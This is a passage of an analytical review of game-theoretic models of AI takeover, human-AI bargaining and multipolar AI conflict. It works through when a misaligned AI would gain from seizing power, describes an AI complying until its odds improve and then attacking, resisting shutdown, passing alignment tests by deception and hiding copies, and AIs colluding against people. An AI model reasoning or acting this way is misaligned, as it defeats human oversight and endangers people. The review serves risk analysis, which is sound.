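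Salib and Goldstein would also attach conditions to the rights. An AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous could lose its property and the right to enforce its contracts. These penalties could deter it because the rights would give it something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their affairs private. They concede that if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, the incentives for peace might fail.

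These replies give better reasons to expect peace than to expect humans to keep control. If AIs owned nearly everything, they could get their way without fighting, and people could have little say in what happens even if they were far richer than they are today. A ban on unlicensed copying would also require the same worldwide inspection of hardware as any other limit on the number of AIs.

The AIs would have to trust humans not to confiscate what they earned. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would have good reason not to, because trade makes humans richer too. Many governments let non-citizens and foreign companies own property but not vote, and few tax them so heavily that the property becomes worthless, since that would destroy the benefits of having them in the country.

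Countries sometimes damage their own profitable trade, and Salib and Goldstein mention an example in a footnote. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they might never be repaid if one was arrested. The seizures were ruining the country's trade, but the king and nobility could do little to stop them. Humans might likewise break a promise to AIs that was profitable to keep, if the people who gained from seizing the AIs' property were not the ones who lost the trade.

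### Why bargains fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, set out by the political scientist James Fearon in 1995, to examine why two sides might fight when both would lose by it. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources in dispute. Each side can then expect to get 40 per cent of the resources by fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent, so a deal is always available if they agree on the odds and can trust each other to keep it.

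Humans and AIs might disagree about their chances of winning a war. If humans think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning and the AIs put their own chance at 70 per cent, the humans expect 64 per cent of the resources from war and the AIs expect 56 per cent. These shares add up to 120 per cent, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely, because the two sides have never fought and scores on tests of AI ability can't be converted into a chance of victory. Each side might also bluff. Many people may be so sure that AIs are mere tools that they see no reason to bargain with them.

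Two sides that agree about the odds of winning a war can still fight if those odds are changing. Suppose humans have a 70 per cent chance of winning today but will have only a 20 per cent chance in a year, because AIs are improving quickly. The world's resources yield 100 units this year and 900 over all later years, and war destroys a fifth of whatever remains. If humans attack now, they can expect 70 per cent of 800, or 560. If they wait, they can get at most 100 this year. After that, the AIs could expect 576 from war, so they would never agree to leave humans more than 324. Humans can therefore get at most 424 by waiting, which is less than they can expect from attacking now.

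The AIs can expect only 240 from that war. Both sides would be better off with a deal that gave humans 600 and the AIs 400. But the commitment problem prevents this deal, because the AIs would have to keep giving humans their share after becoming strong enough to refuse.

Sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous because they leave the two sides no time to adjust their bargain, as they may be able to do when power shifts gradually. Goldstein expects AIs to improve, sometimes in jumps, as developers use more data and computing, and to speed up this progress by helping to design their successors. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as before, which adds to this worry, although the AIs' chances of winning a war may not rise as fast as their test scores.

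Some bargains would shift power between humans and AIs. If AIs accept an off-switch, they become weaker and humans can demand more from them later, whereas AIs that are allowed to improve themselves become stronger and can demand more from humans. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue, because even a small concession changes the next negotiation.

Salib and Goldstein maintain that rights based on trade avoid the trap of shifting power, because both sides gain from them. That seems too optimistic, because trade also makes AIs richer, and wealth can buy computing power and weapons. If the AIs' strength grows faster than the value of trade, humans could still do better by attacking early. The argument for trade is therefore more convincing if something else, such as the cap on AI abilities that Goldstein recommends, keeps the balance of power fairly steady.

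### The missing limits on war

Goldstein also expects that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to contain. Countries at war often observe limits that they never negotiated. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, which are obvious choices that each side expects the other to make. For example, if people can win a prize only by all naming the same positive number, they tend to say "one". Similarly, each side in a war may stop at a coastline, or at the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, because it expects the other to stop there too.

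Most of these limits work because the two sides have similar things to lose. A country may spare enemy cities so that the enemy will spare its own. AIs may have no cities, and possibly no civilians, since any of them might be able to fight. Their data centres may be in human cities, so people could not bomb the AIs without killing other people. A ban on biological weapons would protect only humans.

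In Goldstein's model of this choice, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, restraint is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to show restraint too. Without shared limits, neither side has much reason to think that.

His remedies are meant to create the missing similarities. Humans could give AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. They could also publish what the physicist Leo Szilard called price lists, which would name, for each human city, the group of AI computers that humans would destroy if AIs destroyed that city. Both proposals depend on an AI minding the loss of a particular place or machine, and an AI with copies elsewhere may not.

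### When a takeover would pay

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models a single AI's choice between complying with humans and taking over. The AI earns a reward at every step for as long as it keeps running. If it complies, there is some chance at each step that humans will shut it down for good. Taking over means a one-time loss of reward, but the AI then never faces shutdown again. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds.

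In his main example, the reward is 1 per step and the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step. The discount factor is 0.99, so the AI values each step's reward at 99 per cent of the one before. A compliant AI gets 1 now. The next reward is worth 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 to it, because the AI discounts that reward by 1 per cent and has a 99 per cent chance of surviving to collect it. Each later reward shrinks by the same factor, which gives a total of:

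1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.25

An AI that takes over gives up the current reward but then collects one at every later step, discounted but with no risk of shutdown. The total, before subtracting the cost of the takeover, is:

0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99

The AI therefore gains from a takeover if it loses less than 99 − 50.25 = 48.75 in carrying it out, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI would accept only a much smaller loss. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, the limit is about 3.74. With a factor of 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance, the AI would not gain from a takeover even if that loss were zero.

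The assumption that a takeover is certain to succeed suits a superintelligence better than a human-level AI. To extend Saklakov's example, suppose that an attempt may fail, that failure leaves the AI with nothing, and that making the attempt does not itself reduce the AI's payoff. An attempt is then worth 99 multiplied by the chance of success. This is more than the AI gets from compliance only if that chance is above 50.25 / 99, or about 51 per cent. If the attempt also reduces the AI's payoff by 10 whether or not it succeeds, the chance must be above about 61 per cent.

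A few human-level AIs facing the world's governments and armies would probably have much less than an even chance of taking over. If so, they would do better to comply even if they cared nothing for people. In Saklakov's model, an AI complies only if it is impatient, if it would lose a great deal in a takeover, or if its values rule one out. The risk of failure is a further reason to comply, especially for AIs of limited power. This reason weakens as the number of AIs grows, since a million coordinated copies might have much better odds than one.

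The required odds also depend on how likely humans are to shut the AI down. The table keeps the reward of 1 and the discount factor of 0.99. Apart from the compliance and maximum cost figures in the 1 per cent row, the numbers extend Saklakov's example and are only illustrative.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of complying | Highest cost at which a certain takeover pays | Chance of success needed if the attempt is free |
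|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 | 9% |

An AI that is fairly safe from shutdown has reason to revolt only if it is almost sure of winning, while one that expects to be shut down soon has reason to revolt at worse odds. If each time step is a month, a 10 per cent chance of shutdown per step gives an AI an average life of ten months. AI companies routinely replace old models. They could lower the risk of revolt by keeping old models running, but people also need to be able to switch off an AI that misbehaves. Replacement would matter less to an AI whose successor had the same goals.

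An AI's compliance today is also weak evidence of what it will do later. Suppose its chance of a successful takeover is 40 per cent now and will be 80 per cent in ten steps. Attacking now is worth about 40 to the AI and complying forever about 50, but complying for ten steps and then attacking is worth about 74, so an entirely selfish AI would behave well for ten steps and then attack. Saklakov concludes that an AI should attack at once or never, but he acknowledges that this depends on its odds of success staying the same.

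Saklakov adds a game in which humans, who can also work out whether the AI would gain from a takeover, either trust it or shut it down first. If the AI would lose by taking over, both sides can remain at peace. If it would gain or even break even, and both sides know this, humans do better to shut it down first, and the AI has no reason to wait for them. Peace therefore requires that the AI would lose by taking over and that humans can tell this. The second condition may be hard to meet, because working out the best plan for a complex agent can take an impractical amount of computing. Humans might attack an aligned AI that they wrongly suspected.

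Saklakov also argues that almost any misaligned AI would want to avoid shutdown. He relies on a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that in many simple environments, avoiding shutdown is the best strategy for most possible goals. But developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so the theorem doesn't show how often training will produce an AI that resists shutdown.

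### One AI player or several

All of these models treat AIs as one player. Salib and Goldstein defend this by pointing out that millions of copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker. They also suggest that the first human-level AI might draw investment away from any others. The second point looks doubtful now that several companies have models of nearly equal ability.

Goldstein says his analysis covers a single AI, a swarm of copies or a union of different AIs, provided they can act together well enough to fight. But he also recommends building AIs with very different designs to make it harder for them to coordinate against people. That advice makes sense only if AIs might fail to act together.

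If there are several independent AIs, one considering an attack has to predict whether the others would join it, stand aside or defend the humans. It might also have to fight the other AIs afterwards. These possibilities could change its chance of success and what it would get to keep.

Saklakov conjectures that if even one of several AIs would gain or break even by seizing power, it could start an arms race or a war that drew in the rest. He compares this to a group of countries where one aggressor can end the peace that most of them want. His result, which covers only a single AI, gives the conjecture limited support because it assumes that nobody can stop a takeover once one begins.

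## Models of safety and conflict with several AIs

With several independent AIs, people no longer depend entirely on the goals of one. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, it has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If a large number of AIs survive, about 10 per cent of them will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates.

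Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer in the second world. There might be enough aligned AIs to protect them. Even if most of the AIs were not aligned, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

This reasoning relies on the law of large numbers, so it works less well for a few AIs than for many. If five independent AIs each have a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance that all of them are misaligned is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one is aligned. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would take 22 AIs. The table shows the same calculation for more reliable alignment.

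| Chance that each AI is aligned | One AI: it is aligned | Five AIs: at least one is aligned | Five AIs: most are aligned | Five AIs: all are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 99% | 59% |

Whether five AIs are safer than one depends on how many of them have to be aligned. If one aligned AI can protect everybody, having five raises the chance of safety from 10 to 41 per cent in the top row. If people need an aligned majority, five AIs are safer than one only when each is more likely than not to be aligned. If a single misaligned AI can ruin everyone, extra AIs always reduce the chance of safety, from 90 to 59 per cent in the bottom row.

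Even five aligned AIs might not be safe together. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that individually aligned AIs can form a harmful group, through competition or through feedback between them and human institutions. He also points out that rare failures add up. If 100,000 instances each make ten important decisions a day, and one in a million goes badly wrong, there will be about one serious failure a day.

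### How independent the AIs would be

The table assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If their values are fully correlated, either all five are aligned or none is, so the odds are the same as with one AI. The same may be true of a hundred thousand instances of one model.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that extra safeguards reduce risk less when they tend to fail together. If ten safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten will fail together 10 per cent of the time, so having ten is no safer than having one.

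Real AIs would probably fall somewhere between full independence and full correlation. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some shared feature of their training makes all five AIs aligned or all five misaligned, and that otherwise each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If one aligned AI is enough to save people, this correlation is bad for them. When each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned falls from 41 per cent under full independence to about 25 per cent. If one misaligned AI is enough to ruin people, the correlation is good for them. When each AI has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that all five are aligned rises from 59 per cent under full independence to about 75 per cent.

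The way companies train today's models gives some reason to expect shared flaws, even without the experiments that have measured how alike the models behave. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and easy to add to current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger AI. These three fail in almost all the same conditions, for instance when an AI learns early to pretend to be aligned. Six of the seven techniques may fail if an AI behaves well in training but applies the wrong lesson in new situations.

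Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it covers layers of protection around AI rather than a population of AIs. But if five companies all rely on the cheap techniques, their AIs could well all be aligned or all be misaligned.

Similar AIs could also start to misbehave at the same time without conspiring. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper ends up supporting the account that a discovery became available to all the agents and made many of them willing to attack, without the agents influencing one another at all. If that is right, people could not prevent such an event just by stopping AIs from talking to each other.

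### Whether aligned AIs could stop a misaligned one

The number of AIs that must be aligned depends largely on the offence-defence balance between them. Biology is probably the most worrying case. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that secretly prepares a lethal and highly contagious virus and then releases it. Friendly AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but testing and manufacturing it could take months or years, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime.

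Bengio and colleagues are writing about superintelligences. A human-level AI would find it harder to make the virus, since it would need a laboratory and probably human helpers, but defenders would still have to wait for a vaccine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is much less optimistic about plans for a stable multipolar world because defences will often be inadequate, particularly against biological weapons.

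Defenders also have to hold every domain where a loss would be enough for a takeover. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, observe that if an attacker can win in one such domain, strong defences in all the others are useless. Suppose there are five such domains and aligned AIs have a 90 per cent chance of holding each. If the domains are independent, the chance of holding all five is only 59 per cent.

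A misaligned AI can use stolen money and hacked servers, while an aligned one has to obey the law. Aligned AIs would have some other advantages, such as legal funding, public trust and help from the authorities. But an AI that obeys its owner is no protection if the owner wants to take over.

Otto and SammyDMartin recommend several layers of defence and describe a hypothetical case in which they work. An AI passes its alignment tests, possibly by deception, then hides copies of its core processes in auxiliary systems and gains access to control systems at partner warehouses. Network monitoring detects patterns that no single action would have revealed, and people shut the AI down before it can do much. This outcome depends on the AI needing time to build up its position, which an attack on computer networks may not require.

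The evidence on computer security is mixed. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 contests in which two teams of AI agents each defended a computer while trying to break into the other team's identical one. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each contest lasted 15 minutes. Teams fixed at least one flaw in 54.3 per cent of attempts and broke into the other computer in 28.3 per cent. But they fixed a flaw and kept their services running in only 23.9 per cent, and did both while keeping the attackers out in only 15.2 per cent. Neither of the last two rates differed significantly from the break-in rate.

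The contests gave defenders an initial advantage, because they had full control of their own machine while attackers knew only its network address. The contests also used a model that is now well behind the best. There were only 46 team results, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that attack and defence were evenly matched. The results do show that whether attack or defence does better can depend on how a successful defence is defined.

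Maschmeyer (2025), in *Deception and Detection*, argues that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers need creative deception, which AI models are poor at, while defenders need pattern recognition, which they are very good at. The claim about attackers already looks doubtful. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents worked out how to exploit a flaw from only a rough idea of it, before a public fix was available. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all.

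The balance between attack and defence may also depend on how much effort both sides make. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that, in simple models, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. If that chance is 10 per cent, the attacker can expect to find nine flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number rises to 25 at 50 per cent, then falls to nine at 90 per cent and about one at 99 per cent. Human-level AIs that search thoroughly could eventually make software much safer, but it might first become more dangerous.

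### A race between attack and defence

AIs might also attack each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein developed their Lag-Attack-Defence model to work out when one AI would eliminate its rivals and end up alone. The simplest version has two AIs and four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from when an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals freely and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
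- Lag time is how long after the first AI the second one begins its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long an AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival.
- Defence time is how long it needs to prepare a defence.

The first AI attacks as soon as it can, and the second defends itself as soon as it can. A completed defence always works. The attack comes after the takeoff time plus the attack time, and the defence is ready after the lag time, the takeoff time and the defence time. Takeoff takes equally long for both AIs, so it cancels out. The first AI ends up alone if:

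attack time < lag time + defence time

In one of their examples, the attack time is 100, the defence time 50 and the lag 51. If these are days, counted from the end of the first AI's takeoff, the attack comes on day 100, one day before the second AI's defence is ready, and the second AI loses. If both AIs have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50 per cent longer, the attack comes on day 150. The second AI is ready on day 126 (51 + 75), and both survive. The second AI still starts 51 days late, but the slower attack gives it more time to catch up.

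Limiting resources helps here only because attacking takes longer than defending. If an attack took 50 days and a defence 100, the first AI would win however much both were slowed down. Faster AIs would make defence harder. If both AIs in the original example worked ten times as fast, and the second still started 51 days late, the attack would come on day 10 and the defence would not be ready until day 56. This matters if AIs work much faster than people, as Amodei expects, though faster work might also shorten the second AI's delay.

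Nobody knows these times precisely, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to use the model with probabilities. If each of the three times in the original example is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 days, the first AI has about a 52 per cent chance of ending up alone. If its attack and the defence take 50 per cent longer and the uncertainty stays the same, that chance falls to about 8 per cent.

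Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a short attack time is quite likely, partly because small investments in computer security tend to favour attackers. In another of their examples, someone who is confident that the lag will last months while attack and defence take days should put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more.

The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are nearly level, so assuming a lag of months between the leading developers is no longer very accurate. With almost no lag, the first AI wins only if attacking is quicker than defending. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge (2026) includes the narrow gaps between competitors and physical limits on how fast hardware can grow among the reasons to expect several powerful AIs.

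The gaps between developers could widen again. If two developers are level today and one then improves its models twice as fast as the other, it will be a year ahead after twelve months. METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace, so this could happen unless its rivals speed up too. Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), argues that attack times are likely to be long because turning a breakthrough into power takes years. Rivals need only find a way to resist, which is usually quicker than achieving dominance. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States did not test a bomb until 1945, and the bomb did not give it control of the world. A cyberattack could be much quicker than building a bomb, so this example only weakly supports Wu's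 view.

### When an AI would choose to attack

An AI that could win might still decide that attacking was not worth the risk. In a second version of the model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let each AI weigh its chances against what it stands to gain or lose. The first AI attacks if the expected value of doing so is greater than the value of leaving its rival alone:

p × (value of victory) + (1 − p) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking

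Suppose an AI values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It will attack if p, its own estimate of its chance of winning, is above 20 per cent. If a failed attack is worth 0, p must be above 60 per cent. If a failed attack is no worse than leaving the rival alone, any chance of winning is enough.

A failed attack may leave the attacker worse off when there are more AIs, because each survivor could refuse to trade with it or strike back. Suppose each surviving rival takes 10 off what the attacker would have had in peace. With one rival, a failed attack is worth 50, as before. With four rivals, all of which survive, it is worth only 20, and the attacker needs more than a 50 per cent chance of winning for the attack to be worthwhile.

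Victory also becomes harder, since an AI ends up alone only if it defeats every other AI. If an attack on any one rival has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of defeating all four is about 41 per cent. A failed attack would usually leave only one or two of the four standing, so on the values above the attempt would be worth about 68 to the attacker, compared with 90 for attacking a single rival and 60 for peace. The extra rivals make an attack much less attractive but do not quite deter it. If the four shared the same weakness, one method of attack might work on all of them, keeping the chance of victory at 80 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore see some benefit in AIs that differ from one another.

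The paper also considers AIs that do not know which of them is ahead. An AI might know that the gap is six months but think it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. If it is behind, its rival may destroy it while it is still preparing to attack, so defending itself becomes more attractive. Adding more AIs strengthens this effect, because more rivals might strike first. The paper concludes that having more AIs generally makes it less likely that one will end up alone. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the formulas, and the paper does not calculate how fast the chance falls with each extra AI.

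Reducing the chance that one AI wins outright does not necessarily reduce the chance of war. If each AI has an independent 5 per cent chance of starting a war in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with two AIs and 23 per cent with five. Adding AIs would make war less likely only if each AI became much less likely to attack, as would happen if the extra rivals were enough to deter it.

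Deliberately increasing the number of AIs has other drawbacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that more AI projects would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build power-seeking AIs, or to find and disable dangerous ones. If the AIs are very different, developers may also be unable to align them all by the same method. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more confident about increasing what an attacker loses if its attack fails, and about having people find and fix software flaws before the AIs exist.

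### What the model leaves out

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. The AI that is behind has no reason to make concessions, because its rival could accept them and attack anyway. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might overcome this commitment problem, in which case several AIs would be more likely to survive.

Some of their advice depends heavily on this assumption. They suggest giving AIs less information about their rivals, so that no AI can be confident of winning. This could prevent attacks among AIs that cannot bargain. But in the bargaining model of war, two sides that misjudge each other's strength may fail to find a deal both would have accepted, so secrecy could cause attacks among AIs that can bargain.

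They also suggest making AIs care less about the distant future, so that eliminating a rival would gain them little. In Salib and Goldstein's model of trade, however, peace between humans and AIs lasts only if both sides are patient. Discounting the future steeply might therefore reduce an AI's reasons to keep trading with people as well as its reasons to fight other AIs.

In the model, a defence either works perfectly or fails completely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on how much computing power each side uses in the conflict. In the simplest version, an AI that uses twice as much as its rival wins two times in three. If each side's chance is instead proportional to the cube of the amount it uses, the same AI wins eight times in nine. A small lead in resources would be fairly safe for the rival in the first case but much more dangerous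 in the second.

The AIs in the model all seek power and will improve themselves if they can, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect any survivors to become superintelligent eventually. Wu doubts that AIs would necessarily want to control the world, because an AI with several goals may have a better way to achieve them. A few human-level AIs would also find it hard to eliminate each other permanently, because an attacker might have to destroy every copy of a rival, including backups that its human owners could restore. This suggests that attacks would take a long time, at least until the AIs become much more capable.

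The model's biggest omission may be the role of humans, who would own the data centres that human-level AIs depend on and supply them with power. Governments could also shut down one AI for attacking another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not recommend their model for conflicts between AIs and humans, which they think would look more like conventional war. So the model helps predict whether several AIs would survive, but the claim that this makes people safer still rests mainly on the thought experiment about alignment.

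People could lose control whether one AI survives or many. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a large number of misaligned AIs might compete and cooperate in complicated ways while nearly all humans are powerless. Bengio and colleagues add that AIs might work together at people's expense simply because doing so helps each achieve its own goals.

### People as casualties

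Even AIs with no wish to harm humans could harm them by fighting each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of such a conflict, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They do not estimate how likely a long war would be, and they accept that a high enough risk could make a single AI the better option.

The table of alignment chances gives a rough idea of how high that risk would have to be. Suppose that one aligned AI can protect everyone in peacetime, but that nobody survives a war between AIs. If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, five AIs are safer than one as long as the chance of war is below about 76 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, five are safer only if the chance of war is below 10 per cent. The better people become at aligning AI, the less risk of war they should accept for the sake of having several AIs.

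More capable AIs would not necessarily reduce conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) defines conflict broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. It suggests that AIs could help settle such conflicts by looking for compromises, monitoring agreements or mediating. But people might also adopt AIs to gain an advantage over their competitors, which could make conflicts faster and larger. AIs that solved human disputes could, like adults who stop children from fighting, still have more complicated disputes of their own.

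Saklakov suggests that even two aligned AIs might fight, because their goals differed slightly or because they needed the same limited resource. Groups of humans might also compete for an AI's support, for example by promising to reward its loyalty. An AI with no reason to attack humanity as a whole could then have a reason to help one group against another.

Wu is more optimistic and argues that several AIs would be better than one in the best, middle and worst cases. In the worst case, AIs enslave people, stop needing them, and then remove any who get in the way. A single AI could do this unopposed. With several, some AIs might protect people to stop a rival from benefiting from human extinction, or might be too busy with each other to bother with humans.

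In the middle case, some AIs help people and others do not, so humans can ally with the helpful ones. Humans could do little to influence a single AI that cared about them somewhat but also had other goals. In the best case, all the AIs want to help. Having several is still safer than having one, according to Wu, because any of them might misunderstand what people want. For example, an AI told to make people happy might drug them, and the others could stop it.

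These comparisons leave out how the number of AIs changes the odds of each case. If each AI has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, a single AI produces the best case 90 per cent of the time, but five independent ones do so only 59 per cent of the time. Wu also defines competition between AIs as a situation in which none can destroy or control another. This definition excludes much of the danger of war. If AIs can destroy one another, a rivalry that distracts them from people may also destroy the power supplies and food systems people need to live.

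## The argument over whether AIs would side with each other

Having several AIs protects people only if some of the AIs would side with people, or at least refuse to join the others against them. Since about 2008, writers have debated whether any would, mostly in blog posts, essays and interviews. Their arguments rely on general reasoning and analogies instead of data, and many are about superintelligences.

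### How law might protect people

The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for optimism in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among far more capable AIs to retiring abroad. Someone choosing a country to retire to would want its people to obey the law and leave pensioners' savings alone, but would not much mind what else they valued. Hanson added to the argument a day later in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. In outline, it goes like this:

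1. AIs with different goals will need law to keep the peace among themselves.
2. If AIs develop gradually within human society, they can use the same law that protects people.
3. An AI that helped to break this law by robbing or killing people would have to fear becoming the next victim.
4. AIs will therefore respect people's lives and property, whether or not they care about people.

Hanson illustrates the third step, which matters most, with an imaginary revolt in which short people kill all the tall people in one night. They could probably succeed, but they know that someone might kill the blond people a week later. The first massacre would make the next one easier to organise, so even people who stood to gain would have reason to object. A group well mixed into society is safer still, because its members would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim.

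The AI researcher Katja Grace argues in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* that coexistence need not depend on kindness. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. A plotter has to win over a majority before anyone reports the plot, and everyone the plotter approaches risks punishment for keeping quiet.

Grace's essay also weakens one of Hanson's comparisons. Hanson sees no more reason for AIs to exterminate people than for people to exterminate retirees. But most people would not want to rob the elderly even if they could do it safely, so the safety of the elderly is little evidence of what law alone achieves. Grace suggests looking instead at groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks law usually leaves even these groups much better off, but admits she has not looked into it extensively.

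### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, gives a newer version of Hanson's argument in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). Salib and Goldstein expect legal rights to change the payoffs because AIs will want to buy human labour. Assadi thinks property rights for AIs would protect people even if human labour were worthless and people lived entirely off what they owned.

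Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 US states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the property among themselves. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would then feel sure of keeping their own property, and people would stop working and investing.

The podcast host Daniel Filan questioned this in an interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Alaskans are much like other Americans, so other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. But in an economy where AIs do all the useful work, the AIs could treat those who produce something differently from those who don't, and only people would lose out.

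Assadi replied that AIs become obsolete too. If there are weak, medium and strong AIs, the weak ones can foresee that newer models will make them as useless as people, so they will not want a rule that the useless lose their property.

Filan pointed out that this reply assumes AIs keep improving. If they stayed at human level for good, a working AI would have much less reason to fear becoming obsolete, though people would also still be useful. The reply also assumes that an obsolete AI keeps running and keeps its savings. An AI that expects its owner to delete it when the next model comes out has no reason to protect retirement savings.

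### A stake in existing institutions

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel bases his case more on competition than on fear. In *Give AIs a stake in the future* (2025), he argues that once AIs outcompete people economically, people's whole share of the future will depend on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. He concludes that AIs need their own reasons to uphold them.

People start with a lot of leverage because they own the chips, the capital and the factories, and the first human-level AIs will still struggle with physical work. A group of AIs could try to build its own civilisation in the desert, but it would grow faster if it leased car factories and bought power from people. Patel expects AIs that stay within human law to outcompete any that operate outside it, provided the law is not too burdensome.

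He compares the AIs to American taxpayers. Someone with a six-figure income gives roughly 20 per cent of it to old people, most of them strangers, because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. If the tax rate were 99 per cent, many would leave.

The comparison is imperfect because taxpayers expect to collect the same benefits when they grow old, whereas no AI will become a human pensioner. Patel's argument also works better against one AI leaving than against all of them leaving together. The others can outcompete a single AI that leaves, but if they all leave, no AI remains to do so. People would then have leverage only through things the AIs could not yet make or seize. For a few human-level AIs without bodies, that would include most of what they need to keep running.

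According to a summary by the software company WorkOS, Patel considers human extinction very unlikely but thinks people could plausibly lose control to trillions of AIs that coordinate better with each other than with humans.

### Agreements that leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject Hanson's second and third steps. They set out their reasons in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement. They call it "a hard call" whether there will be one dominant AI or several, but argue that people would not be safe even with several:

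1. AIs will be able to check whether other AIs are trustworthy, for example by inspecting each other's minds.
2. People will not be able to take part in agreements of this kind.
3. AIs can therefore protect their property from each other without protecting anyone else's.
4. AIs that do not care about people would gain by sharing out what people own, so they will.

On this view, robbing people would not give an AI a reputation as a thief, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer steals from the neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. Nobody can say when or how the humans would take over, but it is easy to predict that they would.

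Holden Karnofsky considered a similar objection to his claim that human-level AIs could defeat humanity. The objection is that if many companies and governments had AIs, a balance of power would keep any one of them from winning. Karnofsky replied that if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to work together, the outcome would depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

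Whether the AIs side with each other can decide who would win a conflict between them and humanity. Suppose humanity has a strength of 100 and each of five AIs has a strength of 30. Together the AIs have 150 and outmatch humanity. If one of them sides with people, the balance is 130 to 120 in people's favour. With fewer or weaker AIs, people might win even if all the AIs joined forces.

### Whether AIs could trust each other

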